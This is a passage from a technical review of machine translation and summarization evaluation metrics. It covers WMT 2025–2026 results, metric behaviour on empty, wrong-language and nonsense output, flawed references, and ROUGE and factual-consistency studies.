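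The references are a weak point because, except for some of the poetry, they came from Gemini 3.0 Pro. It translated each text five times, then annotators picked the best version and edited it if necessary, changing 29% of the references. Metrics that rely on a reference may therefore have scored systems higher for writing like Gemini, and one of the ten systems was an earlier Gemini model.

Tian and colleagues used a language model to pick sources that looked hard to translate. When two raters' scores for the ten translations of a source correlated below 0.7, they had the source rated again and dropped it if the raters still disagreed. In the first round, 22% of the sources failed this check. The final test therefore has difficult texts but unusually clear human scores. This makes it better evidence that prompted judges have an edge on non-literal text than evidence of how much learned metrics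 lose there.

### Paragraphs in 14 language pairs

WMT's 2025 round changed the languages, text length and difficulty at once. Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 16 language pairs, many of them new to the task, including English to Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. The segments were longer than before, and a program selected source texts that it predicted would be hard to translate. The texts came from WMT's translation task, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

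These are the averages over the 14 language pairs with references, as soft pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with tie calibration for segments:

| Scorer | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | surface metric | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |

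chrF beat both learned metrics at both levels. At the segment level the top three places went to YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which learns from human ratings. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising, since learned metrics had led in recent years.

COMET-22 trailed chrF by only 0.015 at the segment level but by 0.080 at the system level. Random errors mostly cancel out at the system level, so the larger deficit there suggests that COMET-22 consistently favoured some systems over others. One possible cause is that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on learned metrics. GPT-4.1, by contrast, ranked systems well, but its scores for single paragraphs were unreliable or often tied.

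Lavie and colleagues discuss several possible causes: harder sources, longer segments, fewer segments and more languages.

Hard source texts alone should not reverse the ranking, because every metric scored translations of the same texts. They would hurt learned metrics more only if they also looked less like those metrics' training data. A different selection step may have helped chrF. To save effort, people rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most, and WMT measured that difference with chrF. This left out the segments whose translations would have been hardest to tell apart with chrF.

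COMET may do worse on longer texts because it averages its word vectors. One mistranslated word contributes a twentieth of the average in a 20-word sentence but only a two-hundredth in a 200-word paragraph, where its effect may be lost among the metric's ordinary errors. BERTScore uses the same language model but matches individual words, and it beat COMET-22 on segments, as this explanation would predict. The language model's size does not seem to be the problem, since MetricX-25 has a much larger and newer one and did no better than COMET-22. That comparison is loose because MetricX-25 appears to have worked without references.

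When segments are longer, the same amount of rating work also covers fewer of them, which makes the results noisier. Three metrics of similar design would seldom all reach the top by chance. But all three depend on the same references, so references that happened to suit one would probably suit the others.

The growth in languages fits best with the biomedical results. COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 and one other set of ratings, while chrF needs no ratings. Lavie and colleagues weighted each language pair equally, so very poor performance on a few unfamiliar languages would noticeably lower a metric's average.

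The tokenizer may also cause problems. It splits text into short pieces before a language model processes it, and a tokenizer designed mainly for other scripts may do this badly. The *WMT26* programme lists a paper by G.L. John Salvin and Swapnil Hingmire that diagnoses and corrects a bias of this kind when COMET scores translations into Indian languages. If tokenizers are the cause, adding ratings in the new language would not fully solve the problem.

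The human scores add to the uncertainty. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists re-rate 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 rounds, two for each source text. Two experts agreed on which translation was better in 75.3% of pairs. The original WMT ratings agreed with the experts in only 42.7%, less often than any automatic evaluator tested. WMT's raters had marked just 12% of the errors the experts marked. This probably left many pairs tied, which would explain why agreement fell below 50%.

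If the ratings for other languages are equally sparse, the 2025 agreement figures are too low for every metric. Sparse ratings alone would put chrF ahead of COMET only if the raters mostly noticed the kinds of error that chrF also detects. Some language pairs also had poor references or disastrous translations, which affect some metrics more than others.

Because WMT changed so much at once, the 2025 data cannot show which cause mattered most. Having people rate the same paragraphs both whole and split into sentences would isolate the effect of length. Training metrics on ratings in half of the new languages and testing them on all of the new languages would make the effect of language easier to see.

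### The 2026 results

The latest round ended with a conference in Budapest on October 28–29, 2026. *WMT26* lists the organizers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its new translation models, reprints part of the official ranking. The reprinted figures are averages over eight language pairs: Czech to German and Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi.

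WMT again used soft pairwise accuracy for systems, but replaced the segment-level measure with one from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, called Pairwise Difference Pearson. For two translations i and j of the same source, it compares

metric difference = metric score of i − metric score of j

human difference = human score of i − human score of j

and calculates Pearson's correlation between the two differences over all such pairs.

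This measure penalizes errors on near-ties less than accuracy does. Suppose people give two translations 86 and 84, and a prompted judge gives both 85. Accuracy counts the pair as an error, because tie calibration does not treat the human scores as tied. The new measure counts it as a 2-point error in the difference, which barely affects the correlation.

| Scorer | Kind | System level | Segment level |
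|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | prompted judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | prompted judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | surface metric | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | surface metric | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | prompted judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned metric | 0.822 | 0.540 |
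| COMETKiwi | learned metric, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Strong prompted judges now lead at both levels without using references. They are no longer weak on segments, as they were in 2025, though newer models and the new measure may both have contributed to the change. The choice of model seems to matter a lot. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scores below chrF on segments. Tencent's evaluator, which gives Gemini 3.6 Flash a detailed list of error types to check, scores 0.920 and 0.744, almost the same as the official Gemini entry.

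The learned metrics have not recovered the lead they had in 2022. COMET-22 is 0.009 ahead of chrF on segments and 0.028 behind it on systems. xCOMET-XXL, a larger learned metric that also marks errors in the text, trails chrF at both levels. The rows that Tencent reprints include no recent learned metric such as MetricX-25, so they don't show how well a new one would do.

BERTScore's 2026 result also makes the 2025 ranking harder to interpret. BERTScore was among the top three metrics on segments in 2025, which seemed to repeat the biomedical pattern, where metrics not trained on ratings held up better. In 2026, however, COMET-22 beats it on segments by 0.114. The two years together do not support a general rule that embedding metrics hold up better than learned ones on new text.

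The language pairs probably matter too. On the English–Russian translations that Popov and colleagues re-rated, xCOMET-XXL agreed with experts on 58.3% of translation pairs, about as often as GPT-5.4 did with GEMBA's prompts (57.3% and 58.7%). English–Russian has plenty of ratings, including MQM. On the eight language pairs of 2026, several of which have few ratings or none, the same metric did much worse than the best prompted judges. The two comparisons use different judges and measures, and 300 translation pairs leave a margin of error of about 6 points. The results are therefore only a hint that learned metrics depend on languages being well covered in their training data.

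Scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. WMT (2026) replaced references translated from scratch with corrected machine translations or automatically generated and selected ones. These are likely to resemble machine output more closely, which could help both chrF and COMET. The side-by-side human ratings were also new. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, warn that these ratings may not mean the same as earlier ESA scores, so a threshold that best separated good from bad translations on 2025 data may be wrong for 2026.

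Prompted judges can also make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini to find errors in the 2026 translations, many of which came from speech. In trial runs, the model marked fillers such as "um" as translation errors until the researchers told it to ignore them. They also had it check whole documents for inconsistent names and terms. It found few inconsistencies and often could not locate them, which Kim and colleagues attribute to difficulty keeping track of long texts.

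Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese each included two human translations, one made from scratch and one made by correcting machine output. In both language pairs, the same judge ranked the corrected version first and the other fifteenth. The corrected versions may be more polished, but the judge may also be biased against freer translations, which depart from the structure of the source. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to test either explanation.

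For the least-resourced languages, developers may have no ratings to test on. Garland and Berger wanted to check their prompted judge on Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 existing segments, damaged half of them by deleting words, adding random ones and changing the punctuation, and tested whether the judge could distinguish the damaged segments from the intact ones. They acknowledge that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. Random damage is much easier to detect than a fluent mistranslation, so a judge could pass this test and still give real translations scores that differ from Sámi speakers' ratings.

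## Translation metrics on very poor and very good output

Translations can be out of domain for a metric even when the language and subject are familiar, if they are much worse or much better than those in its training data. Researchers train learned metrics mostly on ratings of systems good enough to enter a competition, and test them on similar systems. In 2024 Freitag and colleagues narrowed the range further by collecting human ratings only for the submissions with the highest automatic scores. Yet developers use the same metrics to monitor half-trained systems and to compare language models whose translations rival a professional's.

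Range restriction makes correlations hard to interpret at either extreme of quality, but some useful tests don't need correlations. Researchers give a metric a translation whose quality is obvious, such as an empty one or one in the wrong language, and look at the score.

### Half-trained systems

The Metric Score Landscape Challenge tests metrics on low-quality translations. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) used six Japanese–Chinese checkpoints, which are copies of a translation system saved at different points in its training. The earliest produces repetitive nonsense, and the later ones improve to a middling level that is still low by competition standards. A system the team entered in the 2024 competition came last on Japanese–Chinese, with an average of 9.2 penalty points, compared with 6.6 for the next worst entry.

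The metrics COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had trouble ranking the worst checkpoints. UvA-MT gave the worst checkpoint, whose output is almost entirely unreadable, about the same score as the competition entries.

UvA-MT scores a translation by the average probability that a version of the language model Gemma 3 assigns to its words, and does not learn from human ratings. Repetition is easy for language models to predict, which may be why repetitive nonsense scored so well. UvA-MT was also poor on ordinary translations, and in 2025 it ranked systems even less accurately than the source-only sentinel.

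COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 do learn from ratings, so their mistakes matter more here. They probably make these mistakes because their training data contain few examples of nonsense. Confusing two unusable systems does little harm to someone choosing a system to use, but it could hide real progress from a developer who relies on the metric early in training.

BLEU and chrF did not have this problem, but this is weak evidence in their favour because Knowles and colleagues had no human scores for the checkpoints and established their order with BLEU, plus a check by an author fluent in Chinese. The comparison with competition entries is also rough, because the metrics scored the checkpoints' output by the document and the entries' output in shorter segments.

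COMET-22 avoided the worst errors, but its scores for poor systems covered most of its range, which leaves little room for good ones. Small differences between good systems can therefore be meaningful. Lavie and colleagues estimate that in 2025, when two systems' COMET-22 scores differed by 0.017, there was an 80% chance that their human scores also differed significantly. For chrF, which runs from 0 to 100, the equivalent difference was 2.8.

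One remedy is to put bad translations into the training data. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) added synthetic examples to both stages of training to make the metric more robust. The next version, MetricX-25, still ranked the worst checkpoints in the wrong order. If it kept those examples, they did not cover every kind of bad output.

### Empty output and the wrong language

Translation systems sometimes return nothing, as one competition entry did for some texts in 2023. Knowles and colleagues paired 40 Japanese texts, from single punctuation marks to whole documents, with an empty translation. People would normally give these the lowest score. MetricX-25 scored them around the middle of the range it used for competition entries. A prompted judge called mr7.2.1 gave most of them very low scores but scored the empty translations of some longer texts in the top half of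 its range.

The team also tested the reverse case, in which the source was empty but the translation was not. Both chrF and mr7.2.1 gave these translations their lowest scores. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a relative of COMET, gave low scores to single words but middling scores to some full sentences and documents. Metrics with this flaw might also fail to penalize invented sentences in an ordinary translation, but that would need a separate test.

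Another test used 18 Japanese segments to be translated into Chinese. One candidate translation was entirely in English, and the other mixed English with Chinese. COMETKiwi and UvA-MT each scored the English version higher in 17 of the 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. Polycand-2 did so once, and mr7.2.1 never did. The baseline metrics that use a reference always scored the mixed version higher because it shared Chinese words with the reference.

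Knowles and colleagues class MetricX-25 as reference-based, which would make it the only such metric to favour the English text. But its 2025 entry appears not to have used references. If so, every scorer that favoured the English text worked without references.

The cause is probably the multilingual language model inside these metrics, which represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever their language. The English texts were the originals from which both the Japanese and the Chinese came, so they conveyed the meaning very well but were useless to a reader of Chinese. Some metrics also seem to ignore information about the requested language. When Knowles and colleagues labelled the target as British English, American English or simply English, no metric's preference between British and American spellings changed.

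### Spotting disastrous translations

In practice, metrics can also miss output in the wrong language. In the 2025 competition, some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The organizers had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, and the scores had shown no major problem with these outputs.

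These failures prompted Lavie and colleagues to run their test of spotting translations with human scores below 10. For each scorer they set a threshold, counted every translation below it as flagged, and calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged translations that are disastrous, and recall is the share of disastrous translations that the scorer flags. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

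| Scorer | English–Arabic | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic results look good for every scorer, but the source-only sentinel reaches 76% without receiving the translation at all. A scorer that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share p of translations that are disastrous. Its F1 is then

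F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every Arabic translation gives an F1 of 76%, so raters must have scored about 61% of the translations below 10. Nineteen of the 45 automatic scorers got exactly 76%, no better than flagging everything. Claude 4 did slightly better at 77%, while the second rater reached 98%.

Only about 4% of the Serbian translations were disastrous, so flagging every translation gives an F1 of about 7%, and the differences above that floor are real. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 score fairly close to the second rater, COMET-22 reaches about half the second rater's F1, and chrF is only 10 points above the floor.

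chrF's result is odd, because Serbian in Latin script shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should get a very low score. Perhaps the raters accepted many of the Latin-script translations, so that chrF raised a large number of false alarms.

A metric that ranks systems well does not necessarily find disastrous translations well. In 2025, COMETKiwi was far worse than COMET-22 at ranking systems but clearly better at finding disastrous translations into Bhojpuri and Serbian. On Bhojpuri, even the sentinel metric, which is given only the candidate translation, reached 54%, compared with 30% for COMET-22.

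All these figures are optimistic because Lavie and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the same translations. Someone using a metric to flag bad translations would have to set the threshold in advance. People had a clear advantage only where translations were often in the wrong language, dialect or script. On English–Icelandic, GPT-4.1 reached 54% and the second rater 46%.

A measure that gives no credit for flagging everything would make the language pairs easier to compare. One such measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

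MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct flags and correct passes, and FP and FN count the false alarms and misses. A scorer that flags everything has no correct passes and no misses, so the numerator is 0 and the result is 0 by convention. In 2026, WMT chose this measure for a new task at the opposite end of the scale, which is to identify error-free translations that a publisher could use without checking.

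### Language models as translators

By 2024, general-purpose language models were among the best translation systems. On English–Spanish, GPT-4 averaged 0.12 penalty points per segment, or about one minor error every eight segments. Metrics trained on the output of older systems might not have worked well on such translations, and Freitag and colleagues made this the main question of that year's evaluation.

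"Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?" concluded that learned metrics still worked well. MetricX-24 averaged 0.721 over the system-level and segment-level tests in three language pairs, and xCOMET averaged 0.719. COMET-22 averaged 0.688 despite its older training data, compared with 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

This is good evidence that learned metrics still led after language models arrived, but it doesn't show that the metrics can rank the best language models against each other. The English–German test included GPT-4 at 1.58 penalty points but also weaker systems at 3.9 and 5.1, and a metric can get much of its accuracy from telling such different systems apart. On English–Spanish, where most systems averaged less than one penalty point, even the best metric barely beat the all-ties metric.

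A change in the kind of system is also different from a change in the quality of the output. A language model may make the same sorts of mistakes as an older system, only less often. The metric would then still detect those mistakes, but most pairs of translations would contain none.

### References that rank below the systems

Good systems create another problem for metrics that use a reference. These metrics give high scores to translations that resemble the reference, which makes sense only if the reference is at least as good as the translations.

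Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked this in *REBEAL* using WMT's MQM ratings, because raters score the human references the same way they score the systems' translations. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% over the three years, though raters were stricter in some language pairs than in others.

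The 2024 rankings exaggerate the change because the German and Spanish raters used faulty speech transcripts. If we leave out speech and weight the other subjects by their number of rated segments, the better of the two German references moves from sixth to second among 19 entries, and the Spanish one from eighth to fourth among 15. The Chinese reference was already second, and its raters had correct transcripts. Even after this correction, no reference comes first, so metrics can no longer rest on the assumption that a translation that departs from the reference is worse.

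Lavie and colleagues' 2025 comparison of good and poor references suggests that poorer references affect some metrics much more than others. The reference was clearly the best translation in five language pairs and ranked around the middle in three. With the middling references, YiSi-1 (0.163) and BERTScore (0.148) lost about as much system-level agreement as chrF (0.152), while COMET-22 lost only 0.043.

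Differences between the languages could explain COMET-22's small drop. GPT-4.1, which received no references, dropped almost as much on the second group (0.030), so we can't conclude that poor references hurt COMET-22. Several other reference-free scorers did better on the second group, by as much as 0.2. If those language pairs were easier in other ways, poor references may have lowered the results for chrF and the embedding metrics by more than 0.15.

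### References with planted errors

To separate the effect of references from that of languages, Kim and colleagues kept each translation fixed and damaged its reference. They started from 705 English segments with carefully corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and created seven kinds of damage. For each metric they report a violation rate, which is the share of segments in which

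score with the clean reference < score with the damaged reference

| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fragments left in English | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "Not" added or removed | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
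| Replaced by another language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Names swapped | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A low violation rate is not always a good sign. The translation has not changed, so an ideal metric would disregard a reference that conflicts with the source and give the same score as before. When the reference is in another language, chrF's violation rate is 0.00, which means that it lowers a good translation's score because of an error in the reference. MetricX-24's score drops by only 0.8 points on average in this case, compared with 7.1 when a neighbouring segment replaces the reference. Kim and colleagues count this small drop as a weakness, but a Spanish reference can still help to check the meaning of a German translation.

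Tolerance of references in another language did harm the metrics' rankings of nine translation systems. Such references reversed the order of 3 or 4 of the 36 pairs of systems for MetricX-24, depending on the language, and at most one pair for chrF.

I am skeptical of the result for swapped names. If a translation contains the right name and the reference now contains a wrong one, the two share fewer characters, so chrF should fall slightly. Instead it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, far more than changing a name could explain.

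One published example suggests why. The clean German reference means "When it is charged, I have a running time of about 4 hours", while the version with a swapped name means roughly "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours", so the whole sentence changed. If rewording often brought the reference closer to the translation under test, chrF would rise for reasons unrelated to names. This would also explain why the chrF score rose by 49 points when few names changed but by only 33 when many did, since each wrong name would cancel part of the gain.

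The 0.98 is therefore probably an artefact of how the researchers built the references. The same problem may have inflated the 0.23 for MetricX-24. A safer test would replace only the name.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect in references with natural errors. They scored an error-free German translation of each segment, using a second human translation, which was sometimes flawed, as the reference. xCOMET-XXL averaged 0.961 when the reference was clean and 0.910 when it had errors. But COMETKiwi-XXL, which doesn't use a reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments themselves must have differed in ways that lower scores.

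### Which mistakes matter when a metric picks the output

A metric agrees less with human judgments if it fails to separate two good translations or gives a high score to a terrible one. These two errors have very different consequences when someone generates several translations and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose 99% of a system's translations are spread evenly between 85 and 90 points in quality, and the other 1% are nonsense worth 5 points. Metric A ranks the good translations perfectly but scores nonsense above them. Metric B always ranks nonsense last but orders the good translations at random.

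| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 98% | 51% |
| Average loss when choosing from 10 translations | 8 points | 2 points |
| Average loss when choosing from 100 translations | 54 points | 2.5 points |

Metric A looks almost perfect on pairwise accuracy because only about 2% of random pairs include nonsense. But the chance that at least one of n translations is nonsense is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for 10 translations and 63% for 100. Whenever one is present, selecting by metric A returns it. Metric B's random choices lower quality only slightly because the good translations are all about equally good.

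Overrating very bad translations matters more when someone chooses from many outputs and the system produces such translations fairly often. With 10 translations to choose from, the two metrics lose the same amount if about 1 translation in 400 is nonsense. Below that rate, metric A is the better choice. In the 2025 Serbian data, about 1 translation in 25 scored below 10, but that figure covers all the systems together, and a system that writes in the wrong script may do so nearly every time. If so, choosing among its outputs would not help, whichever metric was used.

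Metric A is an extreme case. A very bad translation does this kind of damage only if it outscores the good ones, and most failures among learned metrics are milder. MetricX-25 gives empty translations middling scores, which would normally be lower than its scores for competent translations. Those scores would matter more if a developer used a fixed threshold to decide which translations to publish. UvA-MT's score for nonsense comes closest to metric A's failure. The high scores for English text are also a warning sign, although Knowles and colleagues compared that text with mixed-language text, not with good Chinese.

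A developer can easily check whether a metric overrates very poor translations by mixing gibberish, empty strings and wrong-language text with good translations and seeing which get the highest scores. Knowles and colleagues urge developers to run tests like theirs before releasing a metric, or to warn users that it is untested on poor translations.

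## Summarization metrics on new datasets and stronger systems

Summarization has no long-running comparison of metrics like WMT's. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) once held competitions for both summarization systems and metrics, but they did not last. For about a decade, researchers kept testing metrics on human ratings from TAC's 2008 and 2009 rounds, where systems summarized several news articles at once. They used those metrics to compare newer systems that wrote much better summaries.

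The standard summarization metric is ROUGE, a surface metric that measures word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarization papers at three conferences in 2023 and 2024, and BERTScore in 44%.

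### Disagreement about good summaries

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the best TAC systems had become the baselines for later systems to beat. Nobody had collected human ratings of better summaries, so Peyrard tested whether the metrics at least agreed with each other.

A genetic algorithm produced the summaries by combining sentences from the articles and keeping the combinations that a given metric scored highest. Peyrard ran it separately for five metrics and obtained about 1,760 summaries per topic. The "top" set contained summaries that scored higher than those of LexRank, an older baseline, on at least one metric. The table gives Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics.

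| Pair of metrics | Summaries by TAC systems | Top summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S³ | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and S³ | 0.57 | −0.20 |

JS-2 compares how often each pair of words occurs in the summary and in the references. S³ is the only one of the five metrics trained on human ratings. On the TAC data, its scores correlated with human ratings slightly better than the others' did, with a tau of 0.40 against 0.39 for ROUGE-2, but they also disagreed with the other metrics' scores on top summaries.

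Disagreement between two metrics limits how good both can be. A tau of −0.19 means that ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L order 59% of pairs differently. One metric must be wrong on each of those pairs, so at least one is wrong on 30% or more of all pairs. We can't tell which one without human ratings, and Peyrard's main recommendation was to collect them.

The negative correlations are probably exaggerated, because the rule for choosing top summaries lowers correlations by itself. Suppose two metrics are unrelated and half of the summaries score above the baseline on each. The rule removes the quarter that score below it on both. Any remaining summary that is below the baseline on one metric must be above it on the other, so the correlation between the two above-or-below results falls from 0 to −0.5.

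Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis on a sample of Peyrard's TAC summaries but grouped them differently. They averaged each summary's scores over six metrics and divided the range of averages into thirds. The tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. The metrics therefore disagreed within any narrow range, not just among good summaries, as range restriction would predict.

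The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was −0.19 in Peyrard's top set but 0.49 in the top third. Bhandari and colleagues averaged only statistically significant taus, which may have raised the second figure, but the selection rule probably explains much of the difference. They also found that metrics agree less when the reference rewords the article heavily instead of copying from it.

### New ratings for newer systems

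Agreement between metrics can't replace agreement with people. Two groups collected new human ratings for summaries of articles in the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which pairs each news article with the publisher's bullet-point highlights. The highlights serve as reference summaries.

In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) collected summaries of 100 articles from 13 systems and had five people rate each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. ROUGE's Pearson correlation with these ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings instead of raw scores, was about 0.3. Adding more reference summaries did not improve the correlations.

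Part of the problem is that people disagree about what belongs in a summary. In a separate experiment, five people marked the important sentences in articles that averaged about 17 sentences. On average, at least three of them agreed on fewer than one sentence per article. ROUGE thus rewards a system for making the same choices as the one person who wrote the reference.

ROUGE also can't detect factual errors because it doesn't use the source article. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by systems that write their own sentences and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. A summary that calls a teacher the gunman, when the teacher tackled the gunman, can still share most of its words with the reference.

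*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) tested more systems and metrics. Of its 25 systems, 11 were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write new ones). The researchers split each reference summary into about ten short facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6–1", and crowd workers checked which of these a reader could infer from each system's summary.

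On the TAC data, the best metrics were JS-2 and MoverScore, an embedding metric. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 was the best overall, and JS-2 and MoverScore had correlations of around 0.1 or lower with human scores for the extractive systems. A developer who relied on the TAC results would therefore have chosen a worse metric for CNN/DailyMail.

The cause is less clear, because the datasets differ in more than the age of the systems. TAC has several articles and references per summary, while CNN/DailyMail has one of each. Scoring summaries by counting facts from the reference also favours metrics that measure how much of the reference a summary covers, as the versions of ROUGE in this study do.

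MoverScore's correlation for extractive systems was 0.05 at the system level but 0.74 for summaries of the same article. The system-level figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 systems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.57 to 0.63. The crowd workers also agreed with each other less on extractive summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57) than on abstractive ones (0.72).

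Whether metrics got worse on the best systems depended on the metric and the type of system. When Bhandari and colleagues pooled extractive and abstractive systems, every metric correlated less with human scores as they narrowed the comparison to the top few. Among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human scores however few systems were left. Among extractive systems alone, several metrics improved. The researchers did not test these comparisons for significance because they involved so few systems.

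### Systems half a point apart

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the previous best one, and the two tend to be close. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They then measured how often ROUGE ranked two systems in the same order as people did when the systems' ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than that.

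The analysis used the 25 systems from the previous study, known as REALSumm, and 16 systems from SummEval, another set of ratings. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.73 on REALSumm and 0.45 on SummEval. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, tau fell to 0.0 and 0.08. BERTScore did better than ROUGE-1 on SummEval, but its tau also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

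As with range restriction, this kind of drop in correlation doesn't mean that ROUGE degraded. But a 0.5-point gain in ROUGE is almost no evidence that readers would prefer the new system. The high correlations in earlier tests came mostly from comparing systems 5 or 10 points apart.

The SummEval figure is also very uncertain. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those pairs differed by half a point or less. Even if those 24 were independent, the margin of error on the tau would be about 0.4, so the true value could be as high as the 0.45 found for all pairs. The fall from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm is harder to attribute to chance. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and add that there may be too few human ratings to separate such similar systems.

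Scoring more articles can at least reduce the noise on the metric's side. Earlier studies averaged metric scores over the 100 articles that people had rated, although a metric can easily score all 11,490 test articles. Using all of them narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. With only the 100 articles, the interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so many of the older rankings of metrics have very little evidence behind them.

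These studies show that a metric can look reliable because the test includes systems of very different quality, and that the best metric on one set of ratings may do badly on another. Both problems can also affect learned metrics. But except for S³, the metrics in these studies weren't trained on human ratings of summaries, so their failures can't have the cause that Zouhar and colleagues found in COMET, whose training on WMT ratings did not carry over fully to medical text. To find out whether training on old ratings makes these problems worse, we need to test metrics that were trained on them.

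### Detecting factual errors in newer summaries

Factual-consistency detectors are closer to learned metrics. They score whether an article supports its summary. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine sets of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The newest are fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are also old by now.

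The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound summaries that a detector accepts and the share of faulty ones that it rejects. A detector that accepts every summary scores 50%, however rare the errors are. The results below are percentages on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that heavily reword the article.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, oldest systems | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
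|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | not tested | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no answer | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 53.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every detector did worse on summaries from the newest systems. On average, the five specialized detectors lost 10 points and ChatGPT, prompted in four different ways, lost 16. The newer systems made subtler errors than the old ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. Since ChatGPT lost more without having been fine-tuned on these labels, much of the drop probably came from the errors being harder to detect.

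There is no such decline on XSum. Of the four specialized detectors with results for both groups, three did slightly better on the newest systems and the fourth barely changed. A system's age alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well detectors perform on its summaries.

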